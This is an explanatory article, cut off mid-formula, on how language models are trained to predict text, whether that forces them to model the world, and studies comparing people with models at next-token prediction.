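# Superhuman abilities of language models, and whether they model text or the world

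## What a language model is trained to predict

A language model is a computer program that takes the beginning of a text and computes how likely each possible continuation is. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. Developers first train these models to predict an enormous collection of text, most of it written by people, and then turn them into assistants. The resulting systems do better than people at some tasks, and researchers disagree about why and how far this can go. On one view, text is a partial record of the world, so a program that predicts it well enough has to learn something about the world itself, and its abilities aren't limited to those of people. On the other view, the program learns what people write, including their mistakes and omissions. Much of the disagreement is about what exactly the training rewards.

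### Tokens, loss and perplexity

A model reads text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) gives the vocabulary of GPT-2, a model OpenAI released in 2019, as about 50,000 tokens. Since short tokens can spell out any rare word, formula or line of computer code, one vocabulary covers almost everything people type. At each position in a text, the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary, given the tokens before it. After "The capital of France is", the model might assign most of the probability to "Paris", a little to "a" and "the", and a tiny amount to each of the other tokens.

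Training compares these probabilities with the token that actually came next, and no one labels sentences as true or false. The penalty, or loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is measured in bits, so a token given probability 1/2 has a loss of one bit, and a token given probability 1/1000 has a loss of about ten. An algorithm called gradient descent then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, in the direction that lowers the average loss.

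Researchers often report perplexity, which is 2 raised to the power of the average loss in bits. Suppose a model gives three successive tokens the probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The losses are 1, 2 and 3 bits, the average is 2 bits, and the perplexity is 2² = 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. A lower perplexity is better, and a perplexity of 1 would mean that the model gave every actual token a probability of 1.

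At the scale of modern datasets, a model can't get a low average loss simply by memorising. Arora and Goyal (2023) point out in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* that a large model is often trained on each piece of text only once or a few times, and that its loss on new text ends up almost the same as its loss on the training text.

### The lowest loss a model can reach

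No amount of training brings the loss on real text to zero, because writers have choices. After "For breakfast she had", many words could follow, and the best a predictor can do is give each one its proper frequency. Write p(w) for the probability that word w comes next in the data, and q(w) for the probability that the model gives it. The expected loss then splits into two sums over all words:

Σ p(w) log 1/q(w) = Σ p(w) log 1/p(w) + Σ p(w) log p(w)/q(w)

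The first sum on the right is the entropy of the data. It does not contain q, so training cannot change it. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the model from the data, which is never negative and reaches zero only when q equals p for every word. The best possible model therefore reproduces the distribution of its dataset. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues, 2020) calls the two parts the irreducible and the reducible loss. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) adds that the irreducible loss depends only on the dataset and falls as the model gets more preceding text to work from.

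For a sense of the sizes, take the formula that researchers at DeepMind fitted in 2022 to the results of training several hundred models, in the work that produced their model Chinchilla. With N parameters and D training tokens, the loss comes to

1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

in units of natural logarithms. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reads the first term as the entropy of natural text. Chinchilla itself had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, which gives about 1.94. On this reading 1.69 of that is floor, and everything that separates Chinchilla from a perfect predictor of its text fits into the remaining quarter of a unit. The exact figure deserves some caution. It comes from extrapolating a fitted curve, and it depends on how the developers cut the text into tokens. Two years earlier Henighan and colleagues could not get a meaningful estimate of the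 entropy of language even from the largest models of the day.

A quarter of a unit of loss can still include many important mistakes. Arora and Goyal borrow an example from the computer scientist Terry Winograd, in which city councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit "because they feared violence". Any reader is certain who "they" are, so the entropy of that question is zero. A model that splits its probability evenly between councilmen and demonstrators has a loss of one bit, all of it divergence. Arora and Goyal estimate that increasing both parameters and data tenfold roughly halves the divergence. This barely changes the total loss but makes mistakes of this kind much rarer.

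### Diaries and weather

The distribution p describes a dataset, which depends on what people chose to write about and what someone chose to keep, as well as on the events themselves. Suppose it rains in a town on 30 of 100 days, and the town's diarists write on 80% of rainy days and 20% of dry ones. That makes 24 entries about rain and 14 about dry weather, so 63% of the entries are about rain.

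A model trained on the diaries gets the lowest loss by putting the chance of rain in the next entry at 63%. Its average loss on that prediction is 0.95 bits. A model that used the true rate of 30% would have a loss of 1.29 bits, and the difference of 0.34 bits is the divergence term. Training therefore pushes the model towards 63% and away from the true rate. Collecting more diaries from the same people would not help, since they would still skip most of the dry days.

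Real text has the same problem, which researchers call reporting bias. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) give the example that "people murder" is a more likely phrase in text than "people breathe", because nobody needs to be told that people breathe. *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (2022) notes that newspapers mention plane crashes far more than motorcycle crashes, though motorcycle crashes may well be more common. According to *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022), models correctly rate impossible events as improbable because such events hardly appear in text, but they have more trouble telling likely events from unlikely ones because people discuss unusual events so much.

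The diaries also help distinguish three questions that people often confuse. One is what the loss rewards, and the answer is clearly 63%.

The loss also doesn't show what the network represents inside. Suppose one network stores a single figure, that 63% of diary entries mention rain. A second network stores the true rate of rain, 30% of days, which it might have inferred from remarks in the diaries about droughts and reservoirs. It also stores the diarists' habits, which are to write on 80% of rainy days and 20% of dry days, and it combines these figures: 0.8 × 0.3 / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.63. Both networks make the same prediction on these diaries, so they have the same loss. A change in the diarists' habits might distinguish them. If the diarists began to write every day, the second network would need to revise only its figures for their habits, while the first would have no rate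 of rain from which to work out a new prediction.

*Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues for this separation by analogy with evolution. Selection for survival and reproduction shaped the human brain, but a person doing sums is not thinking about reproduction. The essay's example is work by researchers at the AI company Anthropic, who traced how the company's model Claude predicts where a line of text will break. They found that the network represents features of the task along helices in a six-dimensional space and rotates them to compare quantities, although nothing in the loss prescribes helices. The analogy does not establish whether any particular network models the world, which only evidence from inside that network can settle.

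The model's answer of 63% is an accurate forecast of the next diary entry, but it is wrong by a factor of two as a figure for the weather. This is true even of the second network, which stores the true rate. If a visitor asks such a model how often it rains, the reply depends on what kind of text tends to follow that question in the dataset.

How far real models get past reporting bias seems to depend on the subject. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, tested whether models could give the typical colours of objects, which people seldom state. Large models such as GPT-3 did much better than small ones and tracked human judgments more closely, where counting neighbouring words would have misled them. Kamath and colleagues, however, found that reporting bias persisted in models that take in pictures along with text. They estimated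 that only 0.1% of the captions in LAION, a collection of billions, really state where one thing is in relation to another. On tests of position, counting, negation and time order, open-source models scored on average 54 points below people unless their training data had deliberately covered those skills. Neither larger models nor more captions looked likely to close the gap, but captions written under instructions to include the missing information did help. Part of their explanation is that a model can carry over less from one use of "before" to another than from one black object to another. Black looks much the same on a shoe and on a horse, whereas "before a game" looks nothing like "before an exam".

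### From base model to assistant

A model with only this kind of training is called a base model. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* describes base models as predictive models of the text they were trained on. A program generates text from a base model by picking a token according to the model's probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating.

A setting called temperature, T, controls how the program picks. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. At a temperature of 1, the diary model would write about rain in 63% of its entries, just as the diarists do. At 0.5 the share rises to 75%, and it approaches 100% as the temperature approaches 0. Low temperatures therefore produce text unlike the dataset even when the model has learned the dataset's distribution perfectly.

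Developers rarely release a base model as a product. They first put it through post-training, which usually includes supervised fine-tuning (more prediction, but on chosen examples of good answers) and reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model writes an answer and receives a score, which may come from human ratings or from an automatic check, such as whether a sum is right. Post-training uses far less text than base training. *Olmo 3* (2025), an open family of models, used up to 5.9 trillion tokens in the first stage of base training, followed by two shorter stages on more specialised data and longer documents. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives a total of 45 billion tokens for its post-training, less than 1% of the first stage. Reinforcement learning still changes what the model is trained to do. It makes high-scoring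 answers more likely whether or not anyone would have written them, so the best model is no longer the one that most closely copies the distribution of a dataset.

The change affects how far a model's probabilities can be trusted. A model is calibrated if the answers it gives a 70% probability are right about 70% of the time. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* by sampling many answers to each question at temperature 1, grouping those that meant the same thing, and comparing the share of the most common answer with how often it was correct. Base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Models given instruction training with reinforcement learning were not, and neither were base models that reasoned step by step before answering.

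Their explanation, part proof and part conjecture, is based on the loss. If a model is 70% confident on questions that it gets right only 60% of the time, lowering those probabilities would reduce its loss, and training tends to make improvements that easy. The result is about facts as well as text, but on quiz questions the two usually agree, unlike in the diaries. People who write down the capital of France mostly write "Paris", so a model that matches the text also matches the facts.

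*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that post-training hurts calibration even where it improves accuracy. It attributes this partly to tests that give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so a guess can only raise the score. *Represented but misread* (2026) investigates a separate question, whether post-training changes what a network represents or only how the network turns it into answers. It compares base models with their post-trained versions, and for some models it makes the comparison after every stage of post-training.

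### Four meanings of "superhuman"

The diary model may well predict the next entry better than anyone in town, while a resident with a rain gauge easily beats it on the weather. Calling a model superhuman therefore means little without naming the task, the people and the method of comparison. Tom Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, distinguishes four grades of superhuman performance, all measured by squared error (the squared distance between an answer and the truth, averaged over the questions).

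Suppose the right answers to two questions are 10 and 20. Ann answers 11 and 24, and Ben answers 15 and 18. Ann's mean squared error is (1 + 16)/2 = 8.5, and Ben's is (25 + 4)/2 = 14.5.

| Grade | The model's error must be no larger than | Error to match in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | the average of the individual people's errors | 11.5 |
| Medium | the error of the people's averaged answer | 5 |
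| Strong | the error of the best single person | 8.5 |
| Super-strong | the error of whoever does best on each question | 2.5 |

The medium grade is harder than the strong one here because Ann guessed too high on the second question and Ben too low, so averaging cancels most of their errors. But if Ann had been exactly right both times and Ben four too high both times, the best person would have an error of 0 and the averaged answer an error of 4. Either grade can therefore be the harder one. The medium grade can even be harder than the super-strong one. If the truth is 10 and two people answer 9 and 11, their average is exact while each of them is off by one. A model that answers 10.5 then passes the super-strong grade but fails the medium one.

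Cunningham thinks a model that only imitates people can reach the first three grades fairly easily, by averaging out their errors and combining their specialities. He finds the super-strong grade more interesting, but some tasks rule it out by definition. An ordinary sentence means more or less what people take it to mean, so a model can interpret it more consistently than any one reader but cannot be right where all readers are wrong. Many tests have the same problem because they use human labels as the correct answers. If a model spots a dog in a blurred photograph that every labeller missed, its answer counts as an error.

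## The argument that predicting text requires modelling the world

In the diary example, a network could make the best prediction by storing how often it really rains and how the diarists behave. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in a March 2023 conversation with Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, that training on text pushes networks towards solutions of this kind. To compress the statistics of text really well, he said, a network has to learn some representation of the process that produced the text. Miessler (2026) transcribes the central sentence as "This text is actually a projection of the world" in *Ilya Explains How LLMs Create a World Model*. A projection, like a shadow on a wall, keeps some features of the original and loses others.

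Sutskever went further in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, disputing Patel's suggestion that a model trained to predict what people write might match people but never surpass them. He said one could ask a good enough network what a person with great insight and wisdom would do. Even if no such person exists, the network could extrapolate from what it has learned about ordinary people. He reasoned that predicting the next token well "means that you understand the underlying reality" behind it, which for human writing includes people's thoughts, feelings and habits. He expected this extrapolation to work "not indefinitely but to a pretty decent degree".

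The argument has four premises:

1. The process that produces text includes the world.
2. A model that captures this process predicts text better and so has a lower loss.
3. Training finds models that capture the process.
4. Predicting a text can take more ability than its authors had.

If all four are true, a model can learn about the world from text alone, and some of its abilities may exceed those of the people who wrote the text.

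### The world, or the people who write about it

Almost everyone accepts that the world affects what people write, but they disagree about how much information about the world the text carries. In *How far can next-token prediction take us?*, Bill Benzon (2024) objects that Sutskever conflates the world with people's ideas about it. People think about the world and then put their thoughts into words, so a model of their words may come close to their ideas, but it has no access to the things those ideas are about. Benzon adds that the people who wrote the text contradict each other, and that flat-earthers and astronomers, for example, can't be merged into a single wise person.

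A hypothetical example shows the limits of this objection. Suppose every sailor in a fleet believes that the sea is warmest at noon, but the thermometer readings in the ships' logbooks peak at three in the afternoon. A model needs to represent the sailors' belief to predict their letters, and the real temperatures to predict the next reading in a logbook. The model with the lowest loss on all of this text would therefore represent both and distinguish letters from logbooks. Disagreement between flat-earthers and astronomers doesn't undermine the argument either, because a model must distinguish the two groups to predict their writing well.

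Benzon is still partly right. If a user's question reads like the start of a sailor's letter, the most likely continuation repeats the sailors' mistake, even when the network encodes the correct temperature. If no ship had carried a thermometer, the text might contain only the mistake.

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, raised a related objection in a podcast interview in September 2025. He argued that language models learn what a person would say rather than what will happen. Animals adjust their expectations when they see the results of their actions, but a model that copies text gets no such correction.

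One reply to Sutton's objection is that ships' logbooks record what happened, whatever anyone expected, as do repair manuals, lab notebooks and match reports. Training on them therefore corrects a model that predicted a different outcome. The objection is stronger for a model's own actions, because a fixed dataset contains no record of their consequences. Training on rewards supplies some of this information.

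### Text that is harder to predict than to write

*GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (Eliezer Yudkowsky, 2023) makes the clearest case against a human ceiling. Its example is a web page that lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by its factors. One entry might be "11,413, 101, 113". The writer only had to multiply 101 by 113, but a model predicting the entry from left to right has to factor 11,413. A model that can't factor, and spreads its probability evenly over the 143 three-digit primes, has a loss of about 7.2 bits on the first factor. A model that can factor has a loss near zero. If the page gave the factors first, the model would only need to multiply, so the difficulty depends on the order of the text and has little to do with the writer's ability.

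The line is still easy to write when the primes are hundreds of digits long, but nobody knows how to factor their product on an ordinary computer in a reasonable time. Yudkowsky doesn't expect GPT models to do it. He uses the example to show that predicting a text can take more ability than producing it.

His more ordinary example is the results section of a scientific paper. A researcher weighs some mice and writes that they lost 12% of their weight. A model has to predict the "12" from the description of the experiment, without being able to weigh the mice. Some of the uncertainty is noise that no predictor could remove. But reducing the rest lowers the model's loss, even where the researcher couldn't have reduced it before weighing the mice. News reports pose the same problem, since journalists write them after the event.

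Yudkowsky also distinguishes making mistakes from predicting them. An actress who plays a bad speller may be an excellent speller herself, but she has to work out which words the character would get wrong. Prediction is also harder because a writer may spend an hour on a verse, while the model has a fixed number of layers in which to predict each token.

These examples establish the fourth premise. Predicting text can require more ability than people have, and when Shlegeris and colleagues measured people and language models at the task, people did worse. But Yudkowsky also claims that the task is harder than being a human, and that it would therefore be surprising if GPT models ended up thinking as humans do.

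Critics who accepted Yudkowsky's main point rejected this comparison. They replied that brains also predict, since part of their work is to anticipate what the senses will report, and that predicting every signal from the retina perfectly would be an endless task too. They argued that comparing the difficulty of two tasks requires specifying a level of performance for each, and that neither people nor GPT-4 could match the other's actual performance. Yudkowsky answered that he had meant only that the prediction task includes problems too hard for human-level ability. This narrower claim removes most of the disagreement, but it gives much less support to his claim about how models think, because a network could still solve the easy parts of an endless task in a human way.

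### Predictors and simulators

Yudkowsky concludes his post by saying that GPTs are predictors, not imitators or simulators. The term "simulators" refers to a rival account, often called simulator theory, which spread among people who had spent many hours generating text with GPT-3. It compares a base model to the laws of physics, which govern both a student who passes an exam and one who fails it, so the failure is not evidence of a flaw in those laws. Likewise, a base model continues whatever text it is given, and that text may feature a professor, a liar or a thunderstorm. On this account, knowledge and goals belong to the characters, which the theory calls simulacra, and the model is the rule that determines how the scene unfolds.

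When someone tests a base model, a wrong answer may therefore show only what one character would say, and the same network may answer correctly if given a different prompt (the text a user supplies). Simulator theory also holds, as Yudkowsky does, that the abilities of the people who wrote the training text do not limit the network's abilities. Physicists infer laws from a limited number of observations and apply them to situations nobody has observed, and a network might do the same with the regularities in text.

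The two accounts differ over how the prediction happens. The word "simulator" suggests that the network steps through something like the process that produced the text. Yudkowsky argues that the hard part is inferring things like who is writing and what they know from a few lines. He points out that people don't predict how a flint will chip by behaving like a flint.

Two networks could predict a schoolchild's answer to "48 × 25 =" in different ways. One might work through the child's method, including the mistakes. The other might compute 1,200 by an unrelated route and separately estimate how often children of that age get it wrong. Both could give the same probabilities, so the loss doesn't show which method a network uses. One reviewer of Yudkowsky's post complained that he argues only that the training *task* is prediction, which doesn't settle what training produces.

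Another commenter proposed a test of whether a model does its most useful thinking *in order to* predict people or *by* predicting them. The model would first forecast the outcome of a news story directly. It would then predict how a person would reason about the story step by step, and the conclusion of that reasoning would be a second forecast. If the step-by-step forecast is better, a good part of the model's ability comes from repeating steps that people have written down. A better direct forecast would mean the model has picked up something about news stories that people didn't put into words. The commenter expected each method to do better in some respects, and the step-by-step method to be more useful for most practical work.

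### Does training find the process?

A network that could factor enormous numbers would achieve a lower loss, but that doesn't mean any network will learn to do it. Critics often illustrate this with a game of rock-paper-scissors in which a player sees the opponent's move in advance, but encrypted. Perfect play would require breaking the encryption, so in one sense the game is extremely hard, but a network trained on it would win only a third of the time.

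A network has limited parameters and limited computation for each token, and gradient descent can only find improvements that fit within both. So the third premise depends on whether modelling the world is an efficient way to predict text. It often should be, because one fact, such as Paris being in France, helps predict train timetables, novels and tax forms, and storing all those sentences separately would take far more space. In other cases a shortcut predicts just as well, and some networks trained on routes or orbits predict accurately from a wrong model of the world.

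A more basic problem, raised in *Why We Need World Models for AGI* (Alaswad, Alrahhal and colleagues, 2026), is that different states of the world can produce the same text, so the text alone may not determine which one is real. In the original town, it rained on 30 days in 100, and the diarists wrote 24 entries about rain and 14 about dry weather. In a second town, it rains on 60 days in 100, and the diarists write on 40% of rainy days and 35% of dry ones. They also produce 24 entries about rain and 14 about dry weather. No amount of training on these entries could enable a model to determine which town they came from.

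A different kind of text might resolve the ambiguity. For example, a water company's report that the reservoir filled on only 30 days would rule out the second town. Web text contains many such cross-checks on popular subjects but few on obscure ones. Alaswad and colleagues think that more data alone may not resolve the ambiguity, and that a model also needs a built-in preference for certain explanations. Neural networks have such preferences, including one for simple solutions, but the simplest explanation of a text is not necessarily the true one.

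They also ran an experiment with a game, FLUX, whose rules they wrote entirely in ordinary language. They converted the rules into a simulator and used reinforcement learning to train agents in it, giving them direct access to the game's state. These agents won about 79% of games. Language models that worked from text won 11%, and they made illegal moves and lost track of the position. The gap is large but has several causes, because the trained agents had practised this particular game and didn't have to track its state from a written description. The simulator slightly supports Sutskever's argument, since its rules came from text.

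Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, doubts that predicting tokens can lead to human-level intelligence. He and Jacob Browning argued in 2022 that language alone can't give real understanding, and at the end of 2025 he left Meta to start a company that builds world models. One of his arguments is that errors accumulate. A model builds on its own earlier tokens, so an early mistake in a long answer can lead it further and further from anything a person would write. Alaswad and colleagues use the same reasoning. If each token has a 99% chance of keeping the answer on track, a 100-token answer stays on track about 37% of the time, and a 1,000-token answer almost never does.

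The arithmetic assumes that mistakes are independent and permanent. People often make mistakes when they write, then notice and fix them, and a model that can do the same avoids the exponential decline. LeCun's argument therefore applies to models that can't correct themselves, and how well models can do so has to be measured.

### Meaning without contact

In 2020, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller used a story about an octopus to argue against the idea of learning from text alone. Two English speakers live on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It has never seen anything above the water, but it finds patterns in the messages and learns to predict the replies. It then cuts the cable and answers in place of one islander. Small talk goes well. Then the other islander writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to make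 a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus has never come across a bear or a stick, so it can't give a useful answer.

Whether the octopus fails here depends on which messages have passed through the cable. Two islanders would seldom discuss bears, but the web has many survival guides, and a present-day chatbot gives a sensible answer. That wouldn't refute Bender and Koller's main claim, though. They treat meaning as a relation between words and something outside language, and hold that a learner who has only ever had the words can't acquire that relation.

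One possible answer is that a system trained on text has less left to learn about how words relate to the world than it seems. If the similarities among the words "red", "orange" and "blue" match those among the colours, an octopus that saw a handful of labelled colours could work out which colours many of the other words name. Whether text preserves such patterns is an empirical question.

Murray Shanahan, a researcher in AI and cognitive robotics, is more concerned with how people talk about models. He argued in 2022 that someone who asks a bare language model who first walked on the Moon is really asking which words are likely to come next in human text. A person who thinks it is raining can look out of the window and change their mind. A bare model can't check its answers against the world, so Shanahan doesn't think it literally "believes" or "knows" anything. Even if he is right, its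 answers about the Moon may be accurate. His objection is also weaker for a system that can check its answers with a camera or a search engine.

### Comparing text models with image models

If text is a projection of the world, so are photographs, and networks trained on each might develop similar internal representations. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) make this claim in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, and expect networks of all kinds to converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they grow. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners who see only shadows on the wall of a cave.

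To test it, they took pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. A network turns each picture or caption into a list of numbers, and similar inputs get similar lists. For a photograph of a lighthouse, they found the ten pictures that an image model placed nearest to it and the ten captions that a text model placed nearest to its caption. If two of those captions belonged to two of those pictures, the lighthouse scored 0.2. The average score over all the pictures measures how much the two models agree. With 1,024 pictures, chance gives about 0.01.

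Language models that predicted text better agreed more with image models. The highest agreement score was only 0.16, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether this means strong agreement plus noise or weak agreement with major differences still unexplained.

They also give a mathematical reason to expect agreement. It uses a quantity called pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more often two events occur together than they would by chance:

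PMI(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))]

Suppose lightning and wet roads each occur in 4% of moments, and both occur in 2%. By chance they would coincide in 0.16% of moments, so they coincide 12.5 times as often as they would by chance. Their pointwise mutual information (PMI) is the base-2 logarithm of that ratio, about 3.6 bits. Now suppose each event has exactly one picture and one sentence. The two pictures then occur together as often as the two sentences. Certain networks learn to tell observations that occur close together from random pairs, and under mild conditions their measure of similarity equals the PMI plus a constant. Such a network would learn the same similarities from pictures as from sentences.

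Real text does not meet the condition of one sentence per event. The diarists wrote nothing about most dry days, and Huh and colleagues mention that no picture expresses "I believe in the freedom of speech". They suggest that the information the two sources share limits how far agreement can rise, and agreement did rise with longer captions. The hypothesis works well for colour. Similarities learned from how colour words occur together in text roughly match the similarities that people see, as do those learned from how colours occur together in photographs.

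Agreement between two models doesn't prove that either is right about the world. Photographs can have the same reporting bias as text, so a text model and an image model could share a distortion. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that models' representations align but calls the inference from this to an underlying reality unmotivated. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) warns that some of the measured agreement may come from chance correlations.

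In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) checked for two effects that can make larger networks look more alike than they are. Larger networks have longer lists of numbers, which inflates some measures of similarity. They also have more layers, and researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, so a deeper network has more chances to match by luck. Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so they no longer matched the pictures, recalculated the scores many times, and counted only agreement above what shuffled data would normally produce.

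After this correction, measures of the overall arrangement largely stopped rising with the language model's ability. The correlation with ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for one common measure, but stayed near 0.85 for the nearest-neighbour score. As language models improve, they seem to match image models more closely in which things they place near each other, but much less so in how far apart they place everything.

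But "close" meant the ten nearest out of about a thousand. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with far larger collections, which contain closer neighbours for each item. The agreement score between image and text models fell from 0.135 with 1,024 pairs to 0.008 with 15 million. That is still far above chance, but two image models, or two text models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the same test. For a picture of a car, an image model's nearest neighbours might be cars photographed from the same angle, while a text model's might be captions that name the same make. Agreement held steady when the test used the nearest 1% of the collection instead of the nearest ten items. The models share broad categories but sort the contents of each category differently.

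Two other results make it harder to attribute the gap to weak models or captions that lack detail. Among recent language models, those with better scores on reasoning tests no longer agreed more closely with vision models. Captions of several hundred words improved agreement little more than captions of 100 to 250 words. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of network organise fine detail differently, even when the text contains it.

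A broad resemblance between two networks can still be enough to transfer a concept from one to the other. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow (2026) found the direction inside a network that most increases its tendency to produce a given word. Using 1,446 words, but not "dog" or "elephant", they fitted a rotation to align these directions in Llama-3.1-8B, a model trained only on text, with those in Qwen3-VL-2B, which also takes images. They then rotated the text model's difference between "elephant" and "dog" and added it to Qwen3-VL-2B's representation of a photograph of a dog. Qwen3-VL-2B reported an elephant.

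Qwen3-VL was trained on pictures paired with text, so its training could have created the match. To rule this out, Murphy and Brostow tested 19 image classifiers that had never processed any text. A rotation fitted on some of the class names let directions from a language model steer the classifiers' predictions on other classes, and the reverse also worked. This is good evidence that text preserves some of the structure of visible things. However, it concerns categories at the level of dogs and elephants, where Koepke and colleagues also found agreement. People had also chosen and named the classifiers' 1,000 categories.

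### Smell, touch and movement

Pictures test only one sense, but in 2025 Qihui Xu and colleagues compared language models with people on a wider range of features, using ratings of about 4,400 English words. People had rated each word on features such as how emotionally arousing it was, how strongly they experienced the thing it referred to by smell or touch, and how much they used a hand or a foot when dealing with that thing. The models then rated the same words.

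The models matched people best on features that involve neither the senses nor the body, such as emotion. They matched less well on sensory features and worst on movement. Models also trained on pictures did better on visual features, which suggests that the missing information was specific to each sense.

Reporting bias would produce much the same pattern. People write at length about what they feel but rarely explain which muscles they use to open a jar. Some of the loss may therefore come from things people could describe but usually don't, which better descriptions could repair, and some may come from knowledge that people have never managed to put into words. The ratings can't distinguish between these two causes. A network might also represent more about movement than its ratings reveal, because they record only the answers it gives.

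## Predicting the next word: people against models

Yudkowsky argued that predicting text can take more ability than writing it. If so, people should find it hard to predict the next word, which is what language models are trained to do. Anyone can try this by covering a page and guessing each word before uncovering it. Most guesses are wrong. Language models became better than people at this task while they still wrote much worse than people did.

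### Early estimates

For a while, a widely repeated figure suggested that people were better than language models at predicting the next word. In a 2020 presentation about GPT-3, Steve Omohundro put human perplexity at about 12, against 20.5 for GPT-3. The 12 came from a 2017 study by Xiaoyu Shen and others, who estimated it from ratings of sentences without having anyone predict words. According to Shlegeris and colleagues, people rated sentences from 0 (clearly inhuman) to 3 (clearly human), and Shen's team divided the number of 3s by the number of 0s. The team plotted this score against perplexity for the language models they had, fitted a cubic curve, and extrapolated it far past the best model to the point they took for human performance.

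A cubic curve can take almost any value outside the range of its data, and the best model here was a small, older type of network. The method also assumes that text sounds more human as prediction improves, in the same way for people as for models. The 12 and the 20.5 came from different collections of text, though Shlegeris and colleagues think this mattered little. They also dismiss OpenAI's figure of 1 to 2 for people on a test called LAMBADA. OpenAI gave no source for it, and the test covers only single words chosen because they take a lot of context to guess.

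In 1997 Owens and others asked eight people to fill in missing words. They were right 26% of the time, but they could also see the words after the gap. Goldstein and others (2022) found that 50 people taken together correctly guessed 28% of the words in a podcast transcript, compared with 36% for GPT-2. In the classic study, from around 1950, Claude Shannon used guesses by his wife Mary and an engineer, Barnard Oliver, to estimate that English carries between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character. At 4.5 characters per token, that is a perplexity of about 7 to 60. But Shannon wanted to know how predictable English is for an ideal predictor, and used his two guessers as stand-ins for one.

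### 18,530 guesses

Shlegeris and colleagues built a website that showed players the start of a random text from OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. Players guessed the most likely next token, saw the right answer, and then guessed the one after it. The 60 players, who were paid $30 an hour, were staff and advisers of the researchers' laboratory and members of a Facebook group. They made 18,530 guesses and got 29% right.

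GPT-3 got 56% on the same texts. GPT-Neo-125M, with less than a thousandth of GPT-3's parameters, did better than every player. GPT-3 dates from 2020, so these scores are dated. They also differ slightly from those in the 2022 forum post that first reported the results, *Language models seem to be much better than humans at next-token prediction*, which gave GPT-3 49% and placed one player, who made only 70 guesses, ahead of the smallest model.

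Even a perfect predictor often has no good single guess, so a score of 29% is better than it sounds. In an example from *Learning to vary* (2025), 39 people continued the phrase "There are now rumblings that", and only six chose the most popular word, "are". A reader of the forum post who played the game guessed "deserved" instead of "earned" and "drive" instead of "dedication". Both guesses show a good grasp of the sentence but score nothing.

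GPT-Neo's training data may have included some of the pages, so it could have memorised them. To see how much that would help, Shlegeris and colleagues compared the models' accuracy on text from their training data with their accuracy on similar text kept out of it. The two differed by at most 0.2 percentage points, so memorisation probably explains very little of the models' performance.

A more serious problem is that players were used to guessing words, not tokens. When the researchers counted only tokens that were whole words, which make up 62% of the total, the gap between people and models shrank considerably. Part of the original gap may therefore have come from the players' unfamiliarity with tokens. But the filter also removes many rare names, which models know better than people do, so the smaller gap may understate the models' advantage. Fabien Roger, one of the researchers, wrote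 after peer review that the original results had been slightly overstated. He was still confident that the smallest base models in practical use beat people easily.

### How to measure a person's perplexity

Accuracy counts only the top guess, whereas the loss depends on the probability given to the right token. A person can't write down a probability for each of 50,000 tokens, and asking for the probability of the right one would give the answer away. Shlegeris and colleagues instead showed players two tokens, the real one and a decoy, and asked how likely each was to be the real one.

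Suppose the language had only three words and the real next word was "tea". A player finds "coffee" twice as likely as "tea", and "soup" exactly as likely. Relative to "tea", the three words have weights of 1, 2 and 1. These add up to 4, so the player's probability for "tea" must be 1/4. In general, write h(y) for the player's probability for the real token y, and r(x) for how many times likelier the player finds token x than y. Then

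h(y) = 1 / Σ r(x)

with the sum running over the whole vocabulary, including y itself.

A complete sum would take about 50,000 questions for a single prediction. Most of the terms are tiny, though, so the researchers used a shortcut called importance sampling. They drew the decoys at random according to GPT-2 small's probabilities, g(x), and divided each ratio r(x) by g(x) to correct for likely words coming up more often. Suppose GPT-2 gives "coffee" 0.4, "tea" 0.4 and "soup" 0.2. The corrected ratios are 5, 2.5 and 5, and their average over many draws is 0.4 × 5 + 0.4 × 2.5 + 0.2 × 5 = 4, the same as the full sum. The researchers used only about ten draws per prediction.

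Taking decoys from a model creates a new difficulty, because players may try to spot the machine's choice instead of judging which word is likelier. A player who thought GPT-2 wrote exactly like the web should answer 50% every time, which would reveal nothing. The scoring removes this incentive. If the tokens on the screen are x and y, and the player gives x a probability of p, the score is g(x) log p when x is real and g(y) log(1 − p) when y is real. From the player's point of view, the chance that x is real and y the decoy is proportional to h(x)g(y), and the chance of the reverse is proportional to h(y)g(x). The expected score is therefore proportional to

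g(x)g(y) [h(x) log p + h(y) log(1 − p)]

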